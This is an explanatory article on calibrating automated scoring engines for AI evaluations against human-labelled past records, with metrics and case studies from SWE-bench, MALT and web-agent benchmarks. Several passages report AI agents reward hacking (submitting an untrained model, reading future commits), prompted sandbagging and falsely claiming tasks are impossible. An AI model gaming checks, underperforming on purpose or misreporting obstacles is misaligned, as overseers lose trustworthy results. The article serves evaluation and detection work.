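# Calibrating an automated outcome scorer on past AI evaluation records before scoring new model runs

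## What is an outcome-scoring engine, and why test it on old records?

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. One attempt at one task is a *run*. A run can be a single question and answer, but many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, executing commands and editing code. A person can judge whether each run succeeded when there are a few dozen, but a program usually does this when there are thousands, and the published score is a tally of the program's judgments. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe the result of every AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each task and a result in each cell. Any mistakes the scoring program makes are recorded in those cells as results.

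That program is a *scoring engine*. It includes everything used to turn the stored log of a run (the *record*) into an outcome: rules, software tests, a language model that acts as *judge*, the judge's prompt, any threshold, and the code that joins them. Evaluators use different terms for these things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", its record a "transcript" and the scoring logic a "grader". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term "scorers". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "logs" and "scanners".

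"Scoring engine" is an established term in automated essay scoring. ETS, a testing organisation, uses it for e-rater, a program that learns how features of an essay relate to human readers' scores and then scores new essays. People in that field check the quality of the human scores before they check how well the engine agrees with them, as in the series of analyses in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026).

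### One coding task, from run to verdict

SWE-bench is a benchmark that takes its tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects. One issue, from the web framework Django, asks for a change in how Django starts the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database. The code should call the Python function `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable named `PGPASSWORD`. `subprocess.run` accepts only text strings as environment variables, so a password stored as a number breaks the call. The project's own fix therefore converts the password to a string first.

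In a run, an agent receives the issue and the code, explores the code, edits some files and stops. Scoring needs only a small record of the run, which SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes as one line of text with three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch (the lines the agent changed). SWE-bench then prepares a clean container with the project's code, applies the patch, runs the tests, determines whether the patch resolves the issue, and writes a report.

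An evaluator could instead score this patch with a rule that searches it for `subprocess.run` and `PGPASSWORD`. The rule would take almost no compute and return the same answer every time, but it would accept a patch that leaves out the conversion. If the evaluator tightened the rule to require the exact text `str(passwd)`, it would reject an equally good patch that converts the password some other way.

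A test suite avoids the problem of wording by executing the code, but it covers only the inputs its writer thought of. The original test for this task supplied the password "secret", which is already a string. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report 25 patches that pass this test without converting the password to a string. When the team added a test with non-string passwords, all 25 failed.

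A judge would receive the issue, the patch and some written criteria, and return "pass" or "fail". It can accept a conversion in unfamiliar wording, which the strict rule cannot. It might or might not detect a missing conversion, and it might return a different verdict on a second call. Somebody has to test it on patches whose status people already know, because reading its prompt isn't enough to tell how it will behave.

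Many engines combine several kinds of checks. Anthropic sketches one for a different task, fixing a login page that accepts an empty password. It uses two tests, a check that the security log shows a blocked attempt, automatic code analysis, and a judge with a rubric for code quality. Such an engine also needs a rule for combining the results. Either every part must pass, or a weighted total must reach a threshold. Switching between these rules can change the verdicts even if the tests and the judge stay the same.

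Whether the 25 patches are failures depends on what success means. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so a lenient reader would say that the agent did what the issue asked. A strict reader would call the patches defective because the project's own fix handles numeric passwords and they don't. No engine can resolve this by itself. Qualified people have to decide and write down their decision, which is the *reference label* for the record.

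### The engine and the model fail separately

A score depends on the judge as well as the model under test. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect, treats a judge as part of the measuring instrument, and the software handles a judge's failures differently from a model's. Inspect's standard answer-matching scorers count a run as wrong if the model ignores the requested answer format, but Inspect leaves a run out of the average if it cannot read the judge's verdict.

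The Inspect documentation gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one where the scoring code crashes, and one where the judge's verdict is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the two runs it could score. An evaluator who counted the other two as failures would report 0.25 for the same runs.

The differences can be much larger than that. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, the score was 95%. Fixing the engine accounted for only part of that 53-point increase. Anthropic also moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which an agent uses its tools), and some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce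 exactly.

### Scoring the same runs again

An evaluator has to run an engine many times to learn how it behaves, usually after each small change. Using fresh model runs each time would be expensive. It would also make it hard to tell whether a score changed because of the engine or the model, since a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Scoring stored records avoids both problems, because the model doesn't have to run again and only the engine varies. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to apply a new scorer to an existing log without generating any output from the tested model, and gives an example in which four different judge models score one log in turn. By default, Inspect adds the new scores next to the old ones, so the evaluator can compare two engines run by run.

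The SWE-bench software stores each result under the scoring session's name and a task identifier, so submitting a different patch under the same pair returns the old patch's verdict.

Rescoring has already changed published rankings without any agent having to attempt a task again. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and repaired the parser, the code that reads the test output. It found 176 wrongly accepted patches in the benchmark's Lite subset and 169 in its Verified subset, and 18 of 44 leaderboard positions changed on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 Verified patches from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

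These numbers measure how much two engines disagree, but they don't by themselves establish which one is right. Language models wrote the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, and a vote among three models decided which altered patches counted as equivalent to the correct one. *SWE-ABS* compared those votes with human annotations, but the 2,184 rejections are still a second engine's verdicts. To turn the disagreement into an error rate, an evaluator needs reference labels, which are the expensive part.

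### Three meanings of "calibrate"

Evaluators say that they calibrate an engine against human labels, and they can mean quite different activities.

One is *tuning*, which means changing the engine until it matches the labels better. Dubois and colleagues built a judge-based scanner to detect refusals, or runs in which a model declines to do the task. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models gave up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken. They "calibrated" the scanner by rewriting the definition of an indirect refusal to include such claims.

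Another way to calibrate the engine is to measure how often it is wrong and leave it unchanged. A shopkeeper can still use a scale that reads 20 grams too high if they know about the error. For a scoring engine, the errors to measure are how often it passes runs that actually failed and how often it fails runs that actually succeeded.

The remaining sense of calibration comes from statistics and concerns stated probabilities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes it as whether events with a stated confidence of 0.8 occur about 80% of the time. Calibration in this sense is separate from usefulness. If half of all runs succeed, an engine that reports 0.5 for every run is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish successes from failures.

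Even a single document can use "calibration" in more than one of these senses. A table by Dubois and colleagues has a column for "calibration / refinement", meaning changes to the rubric or the threshold, next to a column that lists calibration among the metrics for confidence scores. Calibrating a scoring engine on old records means tuning it and estimating its error rates. It involves stated probabilities only if the engine produces them and somebody relies on them.

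### The order of work

Keeping tuning apart from error estimation leads to a sequence of six steps. Most of it follows advice in Jarmak's chapters on grading.

1. Collect labelled records. People who know the subject write down what counts as success and apply the criteria to completed runs, each on their own, so that vague criteria show up as disagreements.
2. Tune the engine on some of these records. The evaluator runs it, reads the mistakes, changes a rule or a prompt or a threshold, and runs it again.
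3. Estimate the errors on other records. These *held-out records* must have played no part in the tuning, because an engine can come to fit the peculiarities of the examples that its makers studied.
4. Freeze the engine. The evaluator fixes and writes down the judge model's version, the prompt, the tests, the threshold and the code before seeing the data that the engine will score.
5. Score the new runs.
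6. Audit a sample of the new verdicts by hand. The sample has to include ordinary runs as well as suspicious ones. If people review only the runs that some automatic check has flagged, they never see the errors that every check missed.

In practice, tuning and measurement overlap. After changing the definition of an indirect refusal, Dubois and colleagues compared the new scanner with the same validation set as before. By then they had used those labels for tuning as well as measurement, so the second comparison was no longer held out.

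The first three steps also only prepare the scorer, and produce no findings about any new model. That requires a further confirmatory test, in which an evaluator states a claim about a model in advance and checks it on data that did not shape the claim.

Jarmak recounts a case in which the central part of the sequence went well. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) had 1,902 contested cases to decide. Human raters labelled 115 of them, and the researchers checked several language models against those labels before having a panel of five models vote on all 1,902. The 115 cases came from the same pool as the rest, an advantage that an evaluator doesn't have when calibrating on last year's records and then scoring this year's model.

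### Behaviour that has not happened yet

The main difficulty with old records is that they only show how the engine scores past behaviour, while the evaluator needs to know how it will score behaviour that has not yet occurred.

Before building the refusal scanner, Dubois and colleagues tried a simple rule that searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few refusals, but a manual check showed that the wording of refusals varied, especially across model generations, and that some plain refusals contained no obvious keywords. A team that had only one older model's transcripts, and happened to pick the words that model used, could have measured an excellent detection rate that was correct for those transcripts but not necessarily for other models.

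More capable models can also succeed in ways the engine's designers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, on a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the intended solution, but the evaluation marked the run as a failure. If every agent in the old records had taken the expected route, labelling more of those records would not have revealed this fault in the scoring.

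One response is to generate behaviour that agents have not yet shown. *SWE-ABS* uses a language model to write plausible but wrong patches, keeps those that pass the existing tests, and uses them to write better tests. But these patches are limited to what one language model can produce from the known correct patch, and a future agent may make different mistakes.

Old records are therefore better at showing that an engine is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. If an engine accepts the 25 defective Django patches, which are labeled as failures in the reference data, it has a fault that can also affect its scoring of the next agent. Rejecting all 25 shows only that it can catch one kind of mistake. How well its accuracy on old records predicts its accuracy on a new model depends on how closely that model's successes and failures resemble the old ones, which nobody knows before the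 new runs exist. Jarmak advises repeating the calibration for each new model generation and continuing to have humans review a sample after deployment.

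## Which old records can serve as the standard?

Old evaluation records usually include a verdict from the program that scored them at the time. An evaluator who uses these verdicts as reference labels gets thousands of labelled records at once, with no new labelling. Human labels take much longer. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that Microsoft staff and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred examples to test the judges in PyRIT, the company's software for probing models with harmful requests.

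### Verdicts from an earlier scorer

The labels in old records include the earlier scorer's mistakes, sometimes many. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. This review found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

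In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the code was written. One task, from the code checker Pylint, is to show type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions it, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a root-finding function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the fault described and failed the tests for the other two.

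Suppose an evaluator builds a judge to replace these tests and calibrates it against the stored verdicts. If the judge passes a working Pylint patch whose stored verdict is "fail", the comparison counts the judge as wrong. The evaluator can then raise agreement by tightening the prompt until the judge rejects such patches. If the old tests gave the wrong verdict on 5% of records, a perfect judge would agree with them 95% of the time, while one that reproduced all their errors would reach 100%. Adding more records wouldn't help, because their labels came from the same tests.

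The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and these are likely to include tests that reject good work. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362. It was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those. Yu and colleagues did find lenient tests, because they started from patches that had passed.

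OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate is about 30%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. This audit did find lenient tests. The engineers named poor test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. Stored verdicts on SWE-bench Pro therefore contain wrong passes as well as wrong failures.

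Researchers also use verdicts from automated judges as labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies reward hacking, which means satisfying an evaluation's check without doing the intended task. GLM-5, a language model, labelled the passages in the paper's transcripts. Against human labels, GLM-5 had an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Tuning a new detector to match GLM-5's labels also tunes it to match GLM-5's mistakes.

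Old verdicts can still help an evaluator decide which records a person should read first. Records where the old and new engines disagree are good candidates, since at least one engine must be wrong. The evaluator should also label some records where the engines agree, just as the audit of new verdicts includes ordinary runs.

### One reviewer or several

Expert reviewers make mistakes too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed code changes), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, asked software maintainers to review a mix of AI-written patches and the original human-written fixes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296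 AI-written patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed SWE-bench's tests. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

So a rejection by one maintainer is weak evidence that a patch doesn't work. Some rejections may result from inconsistent judgment, and others may be for reasons such as style, even though the code works. METR adjusted its results by using the approval rate for human patches as a baseline. This makes the average fairer but doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong, which matters because calibration compares the engine with individual labels.

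In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) had two people independently label the same sample before comparing any judge with human labels. If people can't apply the criteria consistently, a low score for the judge may be due more to the criteria than to the judge.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chat assistant offers useful help that the user has not asked for. A GPT-5.4 judge marks each response as pass, partial or fail. Seventeen people gave 258 usable ratings of 60 responses. The raters' agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team took a majority vote only for the 45 responses with at least three ratings.

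Adjudication settles a disagreement by giving the disputed record to someone who can look at it more closely, rather than by majority vote. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. Adjudication can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers make confidently. Three experts had reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024, and the 82 faulty tasks still passed.

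### MALT, a labelled set for testing detectors

METR had begun using language models to detect cheating in its evaluations and had no labelled records to check their verdicts against. In 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. The labels describe behaviour rather than success, but they are useful for outcome scoring because a run that passes by cheating has not succeeded.

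| Group | Runs | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 | People reviewed every run |
| Runs in which METR told the model to misbehave | 1,505 | People reviewed every run |
| Reviewed benign runs | 1,014 | People reviewed every run |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No full review; METR estimates 6% label error |

METR found the reward hacking in MALT by searching its existing runs for unusual scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and by having models classify some transcripts. People reviewed each of the 98 reward-hacking runs before it went into the dataset. In one, the agent had to speed up a script that trains a model, and it submitted a link to the untrained model instead. This search was less likely to find cheating that left an ordinary score and none of the keywords. A detector may therefore catch a larger share of the cheating in MALT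 than it would elsewhere.

The search found few examples of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and none of the most severe kinds. METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the text. For example, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR warns that the prompted examples may be unrealistic and are often obvious. A detector that catches them may still miss an agent that hides its intentions better.

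The 6% error estimate for the presumed benign runs implies that about 494 of the 8,229 are mislabelled, nearly three times the number of unprompted runs with a confirmed behaviour. If a detector correctly flags one of those 494, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. METR based the estimate on its reviewed runs, but 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs come from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with only four of the 8,229 unreviewed ones. The estimate therefore holds only if labels for other models are wrong about as often.

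METR tested detectors only on the reviewed runs. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive run a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

The mix of models makes these scores harder to interpret. By METR's counts, a rule that flagged every run by a model other than the two Claude 4 models would catch 71 of the 98 reward-hacking runs and wrongly flag only 26 of the 1,014 benign ones, without looking at anything the agent did. The problem is worse for sandbagging, since all 1,505 prompted runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none of the reviewed benign runs do. METR told its sandbagging detector which model had produced each run, and this made no difference. That is somewhat reassuring about METR's detectors, but an engine tuned on MALT could still learn to recognise a model's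 style. Reviewing some of the 1,801 presumed benign runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a fairer comparison.

METR also warns against treating the label frequencies as base rates, the true rates of these behaviours. A labelled behaviour appears in 62% of the reviewed runs because METR searched for such runs and used prompting to produce more. By contrast, *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 contained reward hacking. On the unambiguous tasks in EvilGenie's own benchmark, the rate was 0.7%. The base rate affects what share of an engine's positive verdicts are correct.

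Combining MALT with other collections gives more records, but their labels may not mean the same thing. MALT labels an attempt to cheat as positive even if the attempt fails. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ on how they treat failed attempts and runs where the agent abandons an exploit and then solves the task properly. An outcome scorer should probably pass a run of the second kind, even though its MALT label would be positive for cheating.

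*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets, including MALT, and kept each dataset's own label meanings. Its main evaluation used six sources. The four strongest detectors that could be tested on all six were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sources with long tool-use transcripts, than on the other four. The cause is unclear because the sources also differ in task, length and labelling method. But an evaluator who reported only the combined accuracy would miss the drop.

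### Choosing which records to label

Some old records don't belong in the sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 stored transcripts found refusals and faults in the agents' tools. If a tool broke during a run, the failure may be weak evidence about the model. The evaluator should decide how to treat such runs before anyone labels them, and apply the same rule to the new runs.

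The simplest choice is a random sample of the remaining records. It can estimate the base rate, the scorer's overall accuracy and both of its error rates for those records, but it will contain few examples of rare outcomes. If 2.3% of runs contain reward hacking, a random sample of 200 will include about five, and finding 50 would require labeling roughly 2,200 runs.

If the evaluator already has reliable labels, they can sample equal numbers of successes and failures, which gives them more of the rare cases than a random sample of the same size. They can then get good estimates of *sensitivity*, the share of truly successful runs that the scorer passes, and *specificity*, the share of truly failed runs that it fails. They can't estimate the base rate from this sample, because they chose the proportions themselves.

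Evaluators don't know the true outcomes before labelling, so they often balance the sample by the engine's verdict instead. Harfi and colleagues chose 20 responses for each of ProactBench's three kinds of test: 7 that the judge had passed, 7 it had marked partial and 6 it had failed. The 60 responses included 12 from each of five models. Such a sample directly estimates how often people agree with each verdict. Estimating sensitivity also requires knowing how often the engine gives each verdict in the full set of runs.

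Their results show how much this matters. Among the 45 responses with a majority label, people passed 15 of the 18 that the judge had passed (83%). They also passed 10 of the 27 that it had marked partial or fail (37%). If *p* is the share of all responses that the judge passes, then

sensitivity = 0.83*p* / (0.83*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)).

In the sample, *p* is 40%, which gives a sensitivity of 60%. With the same agreement rates, sensitivity would be 36% if the judge passed only 20% of responses in the full set, and 84% if it passed 70%. The evaluator therefore has to record how common each verdict is in the full set and weight the results accordingly. The agreement rates are rough because they come from only 45 responses, and the calculation assumes that they hold throughout the full set.

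Balancing by model keeps one verbose or heavily tested model from dominating the sample. It works best when the sample is also balanced by outcome, so that each model contributes both successes and failures. MALT shows what happens when they don't. Balancing doesn't by itself give precise results for each model. ProactBench has about four responses in its sample for each pairing of model and test type, and treats them as a check on coverage, not a basis for statistics.

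A practical compromise is to group the records by model and engine verdict, sample randomly within each group, and note the share taken from each. The evaluator can then weight each group by its true share of the records. An additional small random sample from all the records guards against missing kinds of records that the groups don't capture. Tan and colleagues also set their plan for the sample size in advance, which removes the temptation to stop labelling once the results look good.

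### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need enough evidence to decide the outcome for themselves. Tan and colleagues gave their labellers the user's request, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their outputs, the code and file changes, the logs and the final response. They did not accept an agent's claim that it had followed an instruction unless something else in the record supported it.

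A (record's) label is reliable only if the reviewer saw the evidence needed to judge it. A SWE-bench patch may be enough to judge whether code works, but *EvilGenie* mentions agents on SWE-bench that looked at future commits, which can contain the fix. A reviewer who saw only the patch couldn't tell that this had happened. METR found that hiding an agent's reasoning from the detectors made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect. People labelling transcripts without the reasoning would probably also find sandbagging harder to detect.

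Some information should be hidden from reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a famous model produced a run may expect it to succeed, and one who sees the engine's verdict first may go along with it. Harfi and colleagues hid the model's name, the judge's score and explanation, and the type of test, and showed each rater the responses in a different random order. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers saw the automated analysis only after forming their own judgment. Even when the name is hidden, reviewers may still recognise some models by their style.

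One weakness in ProactBench's blinding is that it excluded any rater who had rated at least five responses and whose agreement with the judge was close to chance. The rule was set in advance and removed only one person. But the study was supposed to test the judge against people, and this rule uses the judge to choose which people to include. Removing those who disagree with the judge most will tend to raise the measured agreement. Comparing each rater with the other raters, or with a few records whose answers are certain, would catch careless work without relying on the judge.

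Reviewers also need a way to say that they cannot tell. In *BenchShield*, the first reviewer of a transcript can mark it "needs_review" instead of guessing. Tan and colleagues address a different situation, marking a rule "not covered" when its condition never arises. For example, if an instruction says to use Excel formulas for calculated values and the agent adds no calculated values, it has neither followed nor broken the instruction, so a reviewer would have no basis for choosing pass or fail.

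The reported results should include the records that reviewers could not decide. Suppose reviewers label 100 records and cannot decide 10, and the engine agrees with 85 of the other 90 labels. Agreement is 94% if the undecided records are dropped, but agreement on all 100 could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on the correct labels for those 10. The undecided records are also likely to be the hardest. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 as a judge made most of its false alarms, and all of its misses, on ambiguous cases.

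### Public records and the judge's training data

The judge may also have seen a public record in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract details of SWE-bench Verified tasks from three other models, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier.

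OpenAI studied models as test-takers, but evaluators use the same kinds of models as judges. A judge that can reproduce the official fix can compare a patch with that fix instead of working out whether the patch solves the problem. It would then look more accurate on public records than on a new private task, where it doesn't know the fix. It might also reject a good patch because it looks different from the official fix. The size of these effects in practice is unknown. Published labels add to the risk because a later judge could have trained on transcripts paired with their labels.

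OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find and remove a file from their training data. METR published only the 7,179 MALT transcripts whose tasks were already public and held back the other 3,740. An evaluator with private records can have people label some of them under the same criteria, then compare the judge's agreement with human labels on public and private records of similar difficulty. Clearly lower agreement on the private records would suggest that the public ones make the judge look better than it is.

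## How is agreement with the labels measured, and how much is enough?

After reviewers label the held-out records, the evaluator runs the scorer on them and compares its verdicts with the labels. In an invented set of 200 records, reviewers label 80 as successes and 120 as failures. The scorer passes 72 of the successes and 36 of the failures.

| | Engine passes | Engine fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
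| Labelled success | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Labelled failure | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

Such a table is a *confusion matrix*, and the usual measures of agreement all come from its four inner counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all records where engine and label agree | (72 + 84) / 200 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true successes that the engine passes | 72 / 80 | 0.90 |
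| Specificity | Share of true failures that the engine fails | 84 / 120 | 0.70 |
| Precision | Share of the engine's passes that are true successes | 72 / 108 | 0.67 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most possible | (0.78 − 0.492) / (1 − 0.492) | 0.57 |

The 0.492 in the last row is the agreement expected by chance. The engine passes 54% of the records and the reviewers pass 40%. If the engine's verdicts were unrelated to the reviewers' labels, both would pass 21.6% of records (0.54 × 0.40) and both would fail 27.6% (0.46 × 0.60), so they would agree on 49.2%.

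J also corrects for chance agreement. An engine that passed a random 54% of runs would have a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.46, which gives a J of zero. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.80 here), which always ranks engines in the same order as J. Many report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and comes to 0.77 here. F1 does not count the 84 failures that the engine identified correctly.

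### The same engine on harder tasks

Suppose the evaluator moves to harder tasks, where only 10% of runs succeed, and the engine's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 1,000 runs, 100 succeed and the engine passes 90 of them. It also passes 270 of the 900 failures, so only a quarter of the 360 runs it passes are successes.

| Measure | 40% of runs succeed | 10% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
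| Precision | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly changes, but it can be high even for a scorer that ignores the runs. On the harder tasks, a program that marked every run as a failure would have an accuracy of 0.90 and appear better than the engine, although its J would be zero.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this reason that evaluators should choose judges by J or balanced accuracy. They show that accuracy, precision and F1 can favour judges that distort the rates people want to compare. The connection between J and comparing models is simple arithmetic. The success rate that an engine reports is

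reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate.

For the invented engine, the measured success rate is 30% plus 0.6 times the true rate. Two models that truly succeed on 40% and 50% of tasks get scores of 54% and 60%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. A higher J preserves more of the gap. Solving the same formula for the true rate corrects the totals, provided the error rates still hold for the new runs.

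### Correlation and constant harshness

Some scorers give a grade instead of a pass or fail, and evaluators often check these by correlating the scorer's grades with people's. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If a scorer grades every answer exactly one point lower than the human grader, the correlation is still 1, even though none of the grades match.

The same thing can happen with success rates. If four models truly succeed on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of tasks, the invented engine gives 36%, 42%, 48% and 54%. The correlation is again 1 and the ranking is right, but every score is too high, by 26 points for the weakest model.

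ETS researchers have a measure that does register harshness. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, start from the "true score" of a response, which is the average that it would get from many human raters. They then ask how much better the engine predicts this score than a guess that gives every response the overall mean. With *r* for the correlation between engine and true score, *M* for the engine's scores and *T* for the true ones, the measure (PRMSE for short) is

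PRMSE = *r*² − (mean of *M* − mean of *T*)² / var(*T*) − (*r* × SD(*T*) − SD(*M*))² / var(*T*).

The middle term penalizes constant harshness or leniency, and the last penalizes spreading the scores too widely or too narrowly. If an engine's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores and have the right spread, but are all half a standard deviation too low, its PRMSE is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Estimating PRMSE requires some records with two or more human ratings. The measures can disagree badly. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test item with a PRMSE of only 0.25, although its weighted kappa was 0.86 and its average automated score almost matched the human average.

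For grades, an evaluator should report the average difference or the average size of the error alongside any correlation. Song describes a similar practice in Microsoft's PyRIT, which uses mean absolute error for scorers that grade on a scale, and F1 and accuracy for true-or-false scorers.

### What 200 records can show

The specificity of 0.70 comes from 120 failed records, and a different 120 would have given a somewhat different figure. Its 95% interval by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, is 0.61 to 0.77. The interval for sensitivity, based on 80 records, is 0.81 to 0.95. J could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.7.

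The interval is still wide after people have carefully read 200 records. For a model that never succeeds, the scorer would report a success rate somewhere between 23% and 39%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many failures, or 480, which means labelling 800 records if the mix of outcomes stays the same.

The calculation also assumes that the 120 failures are independent. If they come from four models' attempts at the same 30 tasks, they probably aren't, because a badly written check will mis-score all four attempts at a task in the same way. The interval should then be wider, and an evaluator can estimate it by resampling whole tasks instead of single records.

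### Rules and judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors for web-browsing agents. It covers 1,302 runs by four models on five existing benchmarks, with tasks such as online shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in a company's IT system. Six experts labelled the runs using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning. On one subset, a second annotator also labelled the runs, and the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The study then compared 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks against the expert labels.

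The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a sensitivity of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts passed. For example, in one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name by itself.

The judges more often made the opposite mistake, passing runs that had failed. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a sensitivity of 83.1% and a precision of 69.8%, so at least three in ten of every judge's passes were wrong.

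Precision depends on the share of runs that succeed, though, and that share varies widely across the benchmarks. For two of the benchmarks, the published success rates and precision figures are detailed enough to calculate the other measures.

| Engine | Benchmark | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | WebArena | 79% | 54% | 91% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o judge | WebArena | 70% | 89% | 76% | 0.66 |
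| Rules | WorkArena++ | 83% | 38% | 99% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o judge | WorkArena++ | 63% | 56% | 94% | 0.50 |

The judge was much stricter on WorkArena++ than on WebArena, wrongly passing 6% of failed runs compared with 24%. Precision alone makes it look more lenient on WorkArena++, because only 15% of runs there succeeded and the judge missed nearly half of those. The rules had higher precision than the judge on both benchmarks, but the judge had a higher J.

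A good J still doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. These are the success rates on WebArena, in percent:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The rules lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 3.8, which reversed their order. The judge also reversed it, by raising Qwen2.5-VL's score by 19.3 points and GPT-4o's by 7.7. If either engine had shifted all four models' scores by the same amount, the order would not have changed. The sizes of these shifts are rough because each model had fewer than 80 runs, but the differences between models are a good reason to calculate an engine's error rates for each model as well as overall.

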